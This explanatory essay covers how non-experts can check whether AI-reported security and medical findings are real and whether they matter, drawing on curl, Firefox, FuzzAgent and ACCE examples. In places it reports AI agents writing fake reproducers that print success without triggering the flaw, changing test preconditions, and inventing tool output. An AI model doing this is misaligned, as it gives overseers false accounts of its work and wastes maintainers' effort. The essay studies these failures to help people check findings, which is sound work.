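# Checking that an AI finding is real and judging how much it matters

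## The separate questions an AI finding raises

AI systems now search software for security flaws, mark abnormalities on medical scans, pick out errors in published research and flag misbehaviour by other AI systems. A finding is a report that a particular problem exists. Findings arrive faster than people can deal with them. The AI company Anthropic (2026), which runs its Claude models over widely used open-source software, describes independent human triage and review as the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose. Triage means sorting findings by whether they are real, how severe they are and how soon somebody has to act. Triage already involves several questions, and it is easy to answer them all at once with a single word such as "valid" or "critical". An invented case helps to separate them.

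A hospital lets patients book and change outpatient appointments on a website. An AI system reads the code and reports that the page displaying an appointment doesn't check whose appointment it is, and that anyone with an account can read a stranger's booking by changing the appointment number in the web address. The report goes to the manager of the outpatient department, who is responsible for the booking system but has never written code.

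### Five questions about one report

One question is whether the finding is real. To check, a colleague logs in as a test patient, changes the last digit and looks at what comes up. The result applies only to that page, version and account at that time. If a stranger's booking comes up, the finding is confirmed, and is also called a true positive. If nothing comes up because another part of the program refuses the request, the finding is probably a false positive, meaning that it describes something that is not there, though the colleague may have done the test wrong. The check is easier when the report includes a reproducer, a script or input that makes the problem happen again. Believing a false report wastes engineers' time and makes them less willing to read the next one. If a true report is dismissed, the security flaw remains while the hospital's files show the matter as closed.

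Even if the stranger's booking does come up, the hospital may have intended that. Parents book for children and daughters for elderly fathers, so the designers may have decided that anyone with the appointment number, which the hospital prints on its letters, may open the booking. In that case the behaviour is real but not a problem. More testing cannot settle whether it is a problem, because that depends on how someone interprets the hospital's rule, or the system's purpose if nobody wrote a rule down. Some software projects write their rules down in a threat model, which lists the attackers and conditions the project promises to withstand. A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone do what the software's security rules exist to prevent, and many bugs do not allow that. If the manager mistakes a deliberate feature for a flaw, fixing it will lock out people who book for relatives. If a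 real flaw is officially accepted as intended, the next person to report it will be told that the hospital knows and does not mind.

Anthropic's method of counting bugs shows that a finding can be real but matter little to the people who run the software. The outside security firms that check Claude's findings count a bug as a true positive even when the maintainer, the person responsible for the software project, is unlikely to fix it. The bug may fall outside the project's threat model or sit in code that nobody can normally reach. Anthropic says it counts this way because the firms reach their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. The resulting rate is therefore evidence of how many findings are real, not of how many matter to the people who run the software.

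If the hospital's rules do forbid what the page allows, the next question is how severe the flaw is. If the page shows only a date, a time and a room number, the harm is slight, even though the flaw breaks a rule. The harm is much greater if the page shows a patient's name beside the words "HIV clinic". Severity also depends on what an intruder needs: appointment numbers that run in sequence are easy to guess, while long random ones are almost impossible. Severity is how bad the consequences are where the problem occurs, given the conditions it needs. Rating it means judging consequences most of which have not happened, so competent people can differ. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact, and the company records up to three ratings for the same flaw, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring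 System (CVSS) turns a set of graded answers into a score from 0 to 10, though the US standards institute NIST cautions in *Vulnerability Metrics* that the score does not measure risk. Rating a flaw too high pulls staff away from something worse, while rating it too low can leave the names of HIV patients readable for months before it is repaired.

Extent is the number of versions, systems, people or occasions that a problem affects. (Many people call it scope, but CVSS has a metric named Scope that means something else.) Even a serious flaw can have a small extent. The page may leak only the eleven bookings that staff moved by hand after last month's update, or the supplier may have sold the same code to sixty hospitals. The test that confirmed the flaw examined only one case, so the manager has to estimate the extent, and more tests of her own page won't be enough. She needs to know who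 runs which version, and she needs the server's logs to see whether anybody has been changing the numbers. If her estimate is too low, her hospital repairs its own copy while the other fifty-nine remain vulnerable, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the published repair. If it is too high, forty thousand patients get a letter about a breach that affected only eleven of them.

The remaining question is what to do. Suppose the flaw is severe and present in all sixty hospitals. The supplier needs two days to write a repair, and until then the hospital can only switch off online booking, in the week when it books winter vaccinations. Two managers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to switch it off or keep it running and watch the logs. The response, which may be to fix, treat, monitor, disclose, wait or do nothing, depends on values and resources. Unlike the other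 mistakes, a mistake here can cause harm through the remedy, as when people miss vaccinations because of a flaw that nobody was exploiting. The same thing happens in medicine with overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. *Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care* (Davenport, 2023) lists what a doctor has to weigh beyond the image, including the patient's own risk and preferences, the available therapies, and the harms of confirming and treating the disease.

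If the flaw is not real or does not count as a problem, the matter normally ends there. Severity and extent are matters of degree, and neither alone determines the response. A trivial flaw may well be fixed the same day if the repair takes a minute. An overseer does not have to take the five questions in this order. If the manager can see that the behaviour would be harmless even if the report were true, she can skip the test.

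### The ladder for medical tests

Medicine separated similar questions decades ago, because a laboratory can run a test perfectly without helping the patient. *A Systematic Review of the Value Assessment Frameworks* traces the practice to a scheme that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. Their scheme covers, in order, a test's technical efficiency, its diagnostic accuracy, its effect on the doctor's thinking, its effect on treatment, and the outcomes for the patient and for society.

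Genetic testing has a shorter sequence of steps with clearer names. In 1997 a US Task Force on Genetic Testing argued, in *Promoting Safe and Effective Genetic Testing in the United States*, that doctors should use a genetic test only if the gene is associated with the disease, the test has analytical and clinical validity, and the result will be useful to the person tested. Three years later, in *Enhancing the Oversight*, an advisory committee to the US health secretary adopted these criteria, added social consequences, and described assessment as a staged process in which analytical validity is necessary but not sufficient. The Foundation for Blood Research then turned the criteria into a review method under an agreement with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The method has 44 questions and is called ACCE, after analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility,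 and ethical, legal and social implications.

*ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, 2005) defines three terms for evaluating a genetic test. Analytic validity is how accurately and reliably the test measures the genotype of interest. Clinical validity is how well it detects or predicts the associated disorder. Clinical utility concerns the risks and benefits of using the test in practice, above all the good and bad health outcomes.

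A laboratory report may show that a woman has a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The report is correct if the mutation is in her DNA. She may still never develop cancer, because the mutation's penetrance (the probability that someone with the genotype develops the disease) is incomplete. Even if she would develop it, the result helps her only if it leads to something useful, such as closer monitoring or preventive surgery. Some other conditions have no effective treatment, a situation that the advisory committee called the therapeutic gap.

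*From Fragmentation to Standardization* (Baccolini, Sciurti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 frameworks for assessing genetic tests and found that half build on ACCE, although most of the 24 are incomplete. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI system that reads tissue slides. It separates five questions: whether the system is accurate under defined conditions, whether that accuracy holds in other populations, whether the system fits safely into the clinic's work, whether it changes decisions, and whether patients do better as a result. Each question needs its own evidence, and "answering one does not answer the next". The paper presents this as a conceptual scheme that still needs prospective evaluation, so it supports the logic of keeping the questions separate but doesn't show whether doing so leads to better decisions.

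The rungs of the ladder match the five questions about an AI finding only loosely. Analytic validity is closest to the question of whether the finding is real, but an ACCE review judges a test over many samples, and the hospital manager has a single report. The nearest figure for an AI system is its positive predictive value, the share of its findings that are real. A high value gives her a reason to start out trusting the report, but it doesn't establish whether this page leaks.

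ACCE has no separate component for deciding whether a finding counts as a problem. The CDC's *Introduction to ACCE* draws the method as a wheel with the disorder and the setting at the hub (for instance, classic cystic fibrosis in prenatal screening), and the evaluation begins only after the reviewers have established both. Nobody has established the equivalents for the booking page in advance. ACCE also splits severity between two components. Clinical validity covers whether the disorder will appear, and clinical utility covers the course it takes.

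Extent is the question that ACCE fits worst. ACCE puts prevalence under clinical validity because a positive result is more likely to be true when the disorder is more common among the people tested. By contrast, the manager looks for the number of hospitals running the faulty code after she has confirmed the flaw, and she uses it to plan the repair and decide whom to warn.

Someone using the ladder also still has to decide whether to act on a result. Palomaki and colleagues explain that its designers wanted ACCE to supply evidence for policy without making recommendations. Clinical utility describes what is likely to happen if someone acts on the result.

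### What an overseer may not know

Answering these questions takes different kinds of knowledge, and a person who lacks any one of them can get stuck. One is knowledge of the technical field. A security consultant immediately sees why a missing ownership check is dangerous and how an intruder would use a program to try one number after another. The outpatient manager could watch the colleague's test succeed without understanding what else it makes possible. In genetics, the advisory committee warned in *Enhancing the Oversight* that a valid test in the hands of a poorly trained provider can pose as much risk as a less accurate test interpreted correctly.

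Knowledge of the particular system or patient is separate, and the manager has more of it than the consultant. She knows that daughters book for their fathers, that the HIV clinic moved onto the website in spring, and that reception still keeps a paper diary for emergencies. The consultant knows none of this on the day he arrives, however good he is. Similarly, a radiologist can read a scan expertly without knowing that the patient is ninety and already very ill.

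Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, whose timelines apply from January 2027, the company will generally defer to the maintainer, who has this local knowledge, when the two disagree about severity. It makes an exception when it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. This exception seems sensible because a maintainer may have no way of seeing what attackers are doing from inside the project.

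Another question is whether the affected patients would rather risk a stranger seeing the name of their clinic for two days or lose online booking in vaccination week. Many would not mind the exposure, but a woman hiding from a violent former husband would, and she may worry more about revealing the time and place of her next appointment than her diagnosis. The consultant can't learn these preferences from training, nor the manager from years in the department, though the manager could ask. The advisory committee made the same point about genetic tests. Some people value knowing about a condition that nobody can treat and others value not knowing, so once a test is safe and effective "only individuals can weigh the balance between negatives and positives". Deciding about a booking system is harder in this respect, because the hospital has to make one choice for all its patients.

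A non-expert overseer is a person who must accept, reject or act on a finding but could not have produced or fully assessed it alone. The term describes a person's relation to a particular finding, not their general ability. The outpatient manager is a non-expert overseer of the booking flaw, even though she is better placed than the consultant to find out whether the missing check was deliberate and to predict how a day without online booking would affect her department.

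## Checking that the finding is real

The outpatient manager can't read code, but she can find out whether the booking page leaks by watching a colleague change one digit. Many findings can be checked in a similar way. Of the available checks, running a script requires the least knowledge and a fresh examination by a specialist requires the most. Each check establishes something narrower than "the report is right", and an overseer who forgets this will believe reports she should still doubt.

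### Running a reproducer

For this check the overseer needs the reproducer (a script or file), the version of the software it applies to, and a statement of what should happen. She runs the software with the reproducer and watches what it does. If the result matches the statement, she knows that this version behaves that way under the conditions the reproducer sets up.

She can confirm a flaw this way that she could never have found, because the search is the hard part and the reproducer contains its result. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on. People and testing tools missed it for 16 years, until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it. A frame of video consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each block of the picture belongs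 to. The table's entries can only go up to 65,535, which the programmers used to mean "no slice here yet", but the counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, so they never trigger the flaw. In a frame with 65,536 slices, however, one slice has the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes outside its memory and crashes. Finding the flaw required noticing that 65,535 had two meanings, but anyone who has the video can confirm it by playing it.

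Experts gain from this too. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, describes early experiments in which AI models only read the code and reported suspected bugs. The false positives made the method impractical. It became useful once the models could write and run tests and drop the suspicions they could not reproduce. When Anthropic sent Mozilla its Firefox findings, the short test cases in the reports let the security team verify them quickly, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*.

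But a reproducer may set up artificial conditions. If the colleague's test account has staff rights, every booking will open, as it should for staff, and the manager will confirm a flaw that does not exist. Mozilla had the same problem. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead reports fewer than 15 false positives in a project that fixed 271 bugs in a single release. In most of them, the AI had changed a precondition, for instance by switching on a preference meant for testing.

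Artificial conditions are sometimes legitimate. Firefox displays websites in a sandbox, a process with few rights, so that an attacker who takes over that process still can't reach the rest of the computer. To look for ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla lets the AI rewrite Firefox's own code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. The altered code represents what an attacker could run after taking over that process. A testing preference that no user would switch on, however, doesn't represent any real situation. Someone who doesn't know how Firefox divides its work can't tell the two cases apart, but they can ask for a list of everything the reproducer changes and show it to someone who can.

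Some reproducers never touch the software. In *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), AI agents running 2025 models wrote reproducers for 20 known flaws in Java software. Of 338 attempts, 116 seemed to work, meaning that the script ran to the end, printed a success message and passed whatever other automatic checks applied. The researchers then traced which lines each of these scripts had executed and found that only 65 had reached the faulty code. In one of the failures, the flaw was in a library that unpacks archives, but the AI wrote its own unpacking routine with a similar flaw, attacked that and reported success. Another script printed a success message even if its own test had failed. Some of the 65 may not have triggered the flaw either, since a script can run faulty code without setting off the fault.

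In some runs, Gezgin and colleagues also required the script to pass through a point in the code that a separate analysis tool picked out. There were 21 false successes out of 64 with this requirement and 30 out of 52 without it. The two set-ups also differed in what the AI was given to read, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference.

An overseer without access to such traces can still run the same script on a control that cannot have the flaw, such as a copy with the suspect feature removed. If the script prints a success message there too, that message is not evidence of the flaw.

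A reproducer that fails proves even less than one that succeeds. After React2Shell, a serious flaw in the React web framework, was published in December 2025, people posted hundreds of scripts that supposedly exploited it. VulnCheck (2025), a company that sells data on exploits, reviewed them by hand and had approved 128 and blocked 127 by 10 December. It describes the first wave as almost entirely useless AI-generated code. But the flaw was real, and a website owner who tried one of the useless scripts could have mistaken a vulnerable server for a safe one.

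*Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (Ni, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often a finding is real even though an attempt to reproduce it failed. The study collected 1,883 Node.js packages in which a conventional analysis tool had reported a dangerous flow of data. The tool built a working attack for 644 of them. Two of the researchers examined the other 1,239 by hand and judged 606 (49%) exploitable.

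Flaws that depend on timing are especially easy to miss. If one appears in an average of one run in twenty, a person who tries twenty times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it.

### Reading a memory-error detector

Many flaws have no obvious effect. A program may read a few bytes that it should not and carry on as usual. Developers therefore build a detector such as AddressSanitizer into a test copy of the program. The detector stops the run when the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data, or uses memory it has already released. It then prints the type of error and the chain of functions that led to it. Grinstead says that "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't", so the overseer only has to supply the test copy and the reproducer and see whether the error appears.

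Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier Claude model had found, but not all of them were vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla issued entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities for 22 of them, and the rest were ordinary defects such as crashes and logic errors.

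"Perfectly" is also too strong when the AI has to write part of the program it tests. A library is code that runs only when another program calls it, so to test one, the AI writes a small program, called a harness, that calls the library with a stream of generated inputs. A mistake in the harness can look like a flaw in the library.

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from libaom, a video compression library. The harness picks one of two image formats at random. In I420, each of the two colour layers needs a quarter as much memory as the brightness layer, while in I444 all three layers need the same amount. The harness always reserves memory for I420, even when it labels the image as I444. For a mislabelled image of 640 by 480 pixels, it reserves 76,800 bytes for a colour layer, but libaom expects 307,200 and reads past the end. AddressSanitizer correctly reports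 an overflow deep inside libaom's own functions, but the fault is in the harness, which gave libaom a format that didn't match the memory it had reserved.

An earlier AI system, PromeFuzz, classified this crash as a bug in libaom. Such mistakes were the rule. Lyu and colleagues checked by hand the crashes that four systems had labelled as library bugs:

| System | Labelled as library bugs | Real | False |
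|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

The crashes were all real, and the question was what had caused them. PromeFuzz gives a language model the chain of functions and a summary of the documentation. In 93% of its errors, the model lacked a fact it needed, either a value in memory when the program crashed or the rule the harness had broken. FuzzAgent, which Lyu and colleagues built themselves, first recovers those values and then uses them to look for the rule.

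*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem. Its AI-written harnesses led to 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, some of which occurred because the harness had freed memory that still belonged to the library. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng (2026) checks each harness for mistakes before testing begins, which caught 58 crashes that would otherwise have become false reports.

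A non-expert can't inspect a harness, but she can ask whether the crash also occurs when the finished program opens a file in the normal way. Seven of the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom meet this condition, because libaom's own command-line tools trigger them. The other fourteen may be just as real, but only someone who knows how programs are supposed to call the library can confirm them.

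If the detector reports nothing, the overseer learns only that this run contained no memory error of the types it checks for. The hospital's page could still show anyone a stranger's booking, because that flaw doesn't require a memory error.

### Checking a formal proof

Some findings are claims about every possible case, which no number of test runs can establish. An AI system may report that a published theorem is false, or that no sequence of requests can make a program reveal a certain record. It can support such a claim with a formal proof, written in a language that a proof checker such as Lean can process. The checker takes a precise statement and its proof, and checks each step. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and assumptions. The overseer doesn't have to follow the argument, which may run to thousands of lines.

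She does have to trust the statement, which puts a non-expert in a weaker position than a reproducer would. Suppose an AI system proves that the booking page shows an appointment only to its owner, but the formal text defines the owner as anyone who enters the right appointment number. The proof is valid, but the page still shows the appointment to a stranger who enters that number. A proof about a program also usually concerns a simplified model of it, so somebody has to judge whether the model matches the hospital's server. Checking for unproved steps takes little skill, because proof checkers can list the assumptions that a proof rests on. If an unproved step is among them, the proof is incomplete.

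*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating whatever a language model writes about a vulnerability as a hypothesis and testing it with deterministic tools. The paper acknowledges that the existing tools have limits on real security problems.

### Comparing the report with its source

Many findings are claims about a text. For example, an AI system may report that a paper misquotes its reference, that a transcript shows another AI system deleting a file, or that a radiologist's report mentions something nobody has followed up. The overseer compares the finding with the passage. If they agree, the AI has reported its source correctly, though the source itself may still be wrong.

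*Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings*, a study presented at the 2026 meeting of the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, tested this on a large scale. An incidental finding is an abnormality discovered on a medical test done for another reason. Emergency doctors often see one mentioned in a radiology report but don't tell the patient. From July to September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the radiology reports at five emergency departments and flagged incidental findings that needed follow-up. Doctors saw the flags in the patient's electronic record when they discharged or handed over the patient, and could mark them as accurate or discordant, or ignore them.

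GPT-4o flagged at least one finding in 4,972 visits. Doctors reviewed the flags in 37.5% of these visits and marked 99.25% of those as accurate. The researchers later judged 11 of the 14 that doctors had marked as discordant to be technically accurate.

These are good results for a narrow task. The doctor was judging whether GPT-4o had read the radiologist's words correctly. If the radiologist had mistaken a blood vessel for a nodule, a flag reading "lung nodule, repeat scan in a year" would still have been marked accurate. The doctor was also not judging whether the patient would benefit from the repeat scan. An AI system that looks for blood clots in the scan itself needs a different check, in which somebody looks at the image again.

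The study also did not measure how carefully doctors compared GPT-4o's output with the radiology report, and a doctor can click "accurate" in a second without opening the report. It examined only the visits that GPT-4o had flagged, so it gives no figure for the findings GPT-4o missed.

An overseer without medical training can still often make the comparison. She can check whether the report contains the word "nodule" and whether it gives the size that the AI system quotes. But she may misread a phrase like "cannot exclude" as an alarm, when a radiologist would read it as a mild caution.

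### Re-examination by a specialist

If none of these checks is available or conclusive, a specialist has to examine both the report and the thing it describes, and reach their own verdict. How independent that verdict is depends on the procedure. The two researchers who reviewed the 1,239 Node.js packages judged each one separately before comparing their answers. A reviewer who starts from an AI system's confident explanation is less independent, and may accept its reasoning and make the same mistake.

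This check takes the most effort, especially when the report is false. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl recalls a tidy AI-written report of an overflow, in proper English and with a proposed fix. He read the code three times looking for the overflow before asking the reporter where it was. A sound reproducer would have saved him the search, and a reporter who had tried to write one might never have sent the report.

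Ding and colleagues point out that a clearly written report used to be a useful sign that the writer had done careful work. A language model can now write a clear report without doing that work.

Specialists err too, often because they lack a fact about the particular project. Anthropic has said that in its Firefox work, it may always have missed something about the code that would make a validated bug a false positive. Lyu and colleagues had 108 FuzzAgent findings left after their own review, then dropped six more because of maintainers' comments. Five of those were disagreements about what the project promises. The sixth came from another faulty harness, which both the AI and the human reviewers had missed.

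### How many of Claude's findings are real

As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 candidates. The company's six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

The 6,009 "confirmed" bugs include real bugs outside a project's threat model and bugs that somebody had already reported, so fewer than 6,009 are new. Anthropic lowered several of its other totals in November after discovering that many findings it had sent to maintainers duplicated its other findings. It accepts that a firm may wrongly confirm or reject a finding, and considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact.

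Another 3,225 findings, 63% of the 5,087 that Anthropic has reported, went to maintainers without this check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and the dashboard carries a warning that this group may contain false positives. Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that its reports "generally" reflect a finding that a human security researcher has confirmed, so a maintainer who receives a report should ask who confirmed the finding.

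In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), an outside critic, doubted an earlier confirmation rate of 91.4%, partly because Anthropic's public ledger then held 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. He also cited curl, where one of five reported findings was a vulnerability. The withdrawals are weak evidence because Anthropic also withdraws an entry if it duplicates a known issue or if an edit to the details creates a new entry, and neither makes the finding false.

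A more serious problem is that 31,590 candidates have had no outside review, and the reviewed ones were not chosen at random. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or highly severe. Carlini and colleagues also describe a filter in which another copy of Claude checks whether each report is "real and interesting". The full list, however, includes every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before any triage. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports this objection from the security company Echo, using figures from May. The firms had by then confirmed 90.8% of 1,900 findings, but that rate may reflect only the quality of the best candidates.

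We can infer little about the 31,590 unreviewed candidates from the reviewed ones. The share of the whole list that is real could be anywhere from 15.8%, if none of the unreviewed candidates are real, to 99.0%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but a rate of 50% among the unreviewed candidates would fit the published figures as well as a rate of 90%. Reviewing thousands more of the most promising candidates would hardly reduce this uncertainty.

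Anthropic could estimate the share of unreviewed candidates that are real from a small random sample. Suppose it sent 200 of them to the firms. If a share *p* of the sample proved real, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200). With 160 real findings, *p* would be 0.8 and the margin would be 5.5 percentage points.

| Real findings in the sample of 200 | Estimated rate | 95% range | Real findings among the 31,590 |
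|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 94% | 91–97% | 28,700–30,700 |
| 160 | 80% | 74–86% | 23,500–27,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 43–57% | 13,600–18,000 |

If someone repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. The margin is at most seven points and would be almost the same for a list of three million candidates, because it depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the list size. The work would amount to about 3% of the reviews the firms have already done.

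However, the firms have to decide on every case in the sample. If they could not decide on 20 of the 200, the report should count all 20 as false for the low end of the range and as real for the high end, which widens the range by ten points. The margin of error also accounts only for chance in the choice of cases, not for the firms' mistakes.

The emergency-department figures have the same weakness. Doctors chose which flags to open, perhaps those that looked plausible or came up on a quiet shift, so the 99.25% can't be extended to the 62.5% of visits in which nobody responded.

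### What a non-expert can do, and when to call an expert

A non-expert with a good reproducer can often settle whether a finding is real. She should run it on an ordinary installation, not one the reporter has prepared. A reproducer for a security flaw may be a working attack, so she should run it on a separate copy with no real patient data. (Mozilla runs its tests on isolated virtual machines, which it destroys afterwards.) If the flaw appears, she repeats the run on a control.

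She should also read the tools' original output. Ding and colleagues describe AI agents that misread or invent tool output, which makes an analysis look verified. She can search for any function, CVE number or quotation that a report names. If it doesn't exist, she has good reason to doubt the report, even if she doesn't understand the rest. When a supplier quotes an accuracy rate, she can ask how the cases behind it were chosen.

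Several signs mean that the person checking a finding needs help. The report may have no reproducer, or one that changes settings, alters the source code or includes its own test harness. The flaw may appear on only some runs. A formal proof may rest on a statement that she can't put into her own words, or the whole finding may depend on a source that could be wrong, such as a single radiologist's reading.

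She should also consult an expert when the reproducer fails but the problem would cause serious harm if the report were true. Until an expert is available, she should record the report as unconfirmed rather than false.

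## Deciding whether a real finding counts as a problem

When a stranger's booking appears on the screen, the outpatient manager knows what the page does, but not whether the hospital intended it. To find out, she has to compare the page's behaviour with the designers' intentions, the warnings in the instructions, and the hospital's promises about which intruders it would keep out.

Software projects make the same comparison when they decide whether a bug (behaviour the developers did not intend) also breaks their security rules and so counts as a vulnerability. Maintainers just repair an ordinary bug, but when they confirm a vulnerability, they usually also publish a warning and an entry in the CVE catalogue, and everyone who runs the software has to find out whether it affects them.

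### Intentions, documentation and attackers

The data-transfer program curl is used in phones, cars and televisions. Its vulnerability disclosure policy includes a long list of behaviours that the maintainers do not treat as vulnerabilities. The list serves as a large part of curl's threat model, and the maintainers exclude these behaviours for several reasons.

Some real findings describe intended behaviour. For example, a server can send curl text with control codes that move the cursor or change colours in the user's terminal, and so mislead the user about what they are looking at. But curl is meant to pass on what the server sends, and people also use such codes for good purposes, so an AI system could produce a flawless reproducer without having found a problem. curl also supports old and weak algorithms such as DES and MD5, but uses them only when the user picks an option or protocol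 that needs them.

In other cases the answer depends on the documentation. Other programs can call curl's code as a library, libcurl, and the maintainers guarantee that it is secure only if those programs use it as documented. If a flaw appears only when a program does something the manual warns against, the maintainers will probably attribute the flaw to that program. They accept that people can interpret the manual differently, and that discussion may persuade them that the flaw is a security problem. In his weekly email of 11 April 2026, *Daniel's week*, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes that the project had confirmed one of that week's seven security reports, and that several recent reports had resulted from unclear documentation. In such cases the AI has found a real problem, but the maintainers can fix it by rewriting a sentence in the manual.

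Other entries on the list concern what an attacker gains. If a malicious server can make curl crash, that is a bug, but the maintainers will usually not call it a vulnerability because the server could already ruin the transfer by stalling or sending an enormous amount of data. Similarly, an attacker who can trick someone into running a strange curl command could trick them into running one that deletes their files. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, says that if a program already requires root access, meaning full control of the computer, its ability to take privileged actions is not a vulnerability.

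A threat model records these decisions before a given report arrives. It also states the project's assumptions, such as that nobody else controls the user's account. The CNCF advises projects to add the types of bugs that people often report but are not vulnerabilities.

### What curl's maintainers made of the AI findings

In November 2026 the maintainers received 45 reported vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium. The same email contained 23 findings that the scanner had itself classed as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed. Stenberg gives their initial verdicts on the 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

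| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Reverse of the truth | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real defect and 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. The other 36 real defects (80% of the findings) were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the security reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". A supplier could honestly advertise the 91% while a maintainer complained about the 11%. The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard is comparable to the 91%, not the 11%.

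The 11% also depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently begun to tighten their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, and they now class more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. If five more of the 45 findings would have qualified under the old criteria, the rate would have been 22%. The 91% would not have changed. Anyone who compares two AI tools by the share of their findings that a project accepts as vulnerabilities should check that the project applied the same criteria to both.

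Stenberg's reason for the higher bar is that AI models combine curl's many options in odd sequences until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use that sequence. In other cases the unexpected thing happens every time, so a developer would notice it immediately. In either case, an official vulnerability entry would protect nobody, but people around the world would have to act on it. This argument is reasonable for the typical case, but it relies on the maintainers' guess about how other people use curl.

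The one reversed finding would have been the most dangerous to act on. The AI mistook curl's correct approach for the flaw, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Someone who accepted the whole batch because 91% of it was sound would have made curl less safe.

An earlier scan produced a similar result on a smaller scale. In May 2026 someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results, which included five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent some hours on the five, accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg calls the other three false positives because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings. The shortcomings did exist, so Mythos Preview's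 only mistake with these three was to treat them as flaws that the project had promised to prevent.

In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. Stenberg wrote on 12 June that curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The security company Aisle has found more vulnerabilities in curl, with 35 published in about a year. Stenberg credits Aisle's skilled staff as well as its AI tools, but he doesn't say how many findings Aisle reported, so its success rate can't be compared with the others. OSS Scanner's findings in November were mostly trivial, but an Anthropic researcher had used it in September to find a high-severity flaw in curl.

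The reports that curl receives from the public have improved too. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that, by early July 2025, about 5% of that year's submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. By April 2026, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen to 15–16%. Better AI models may be only part of the explanation, because curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, which removed a reason to send in guesses.

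Over a longer period, the share of reports that are vulnerabilities has hardly changed. Stenberg, posting as bagder, wrote that the reward programme received 520 reports in its first six years, of which 78 (15%) were vulnerabilities and 104 (20%) were bugs but not vulnerabilities. Adding April's 15–16% to the 43% of reports that were ordinary bugs means that nearly six in ten reports in 2026 described a real defect, compared with 35% in those six years, and almost all of the increase is in ordinary bugs. Maintainers now spend less time identifying nonsense reports and more time deciding whether a true report is a security matter.

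Experts find it hard to decide whether a real finding counts as a problem. Stenberg wrote in an email of 18 April that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for curl's next release, then changed his mind and classed it as just a bug. He thinks AI models are still bad at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs, and that the people who report bugs are no better.

### Preconditions that do the damage

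Many true reports contain an "if", and the harm comes from whatever follows it. A developer who publishes as defnull gives four examples from reports he received in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*:

- A web application shows visitors the files in a public folder. If that folder contains a link to the system file that lists the computer's accounts, visitors may be able to read that file.
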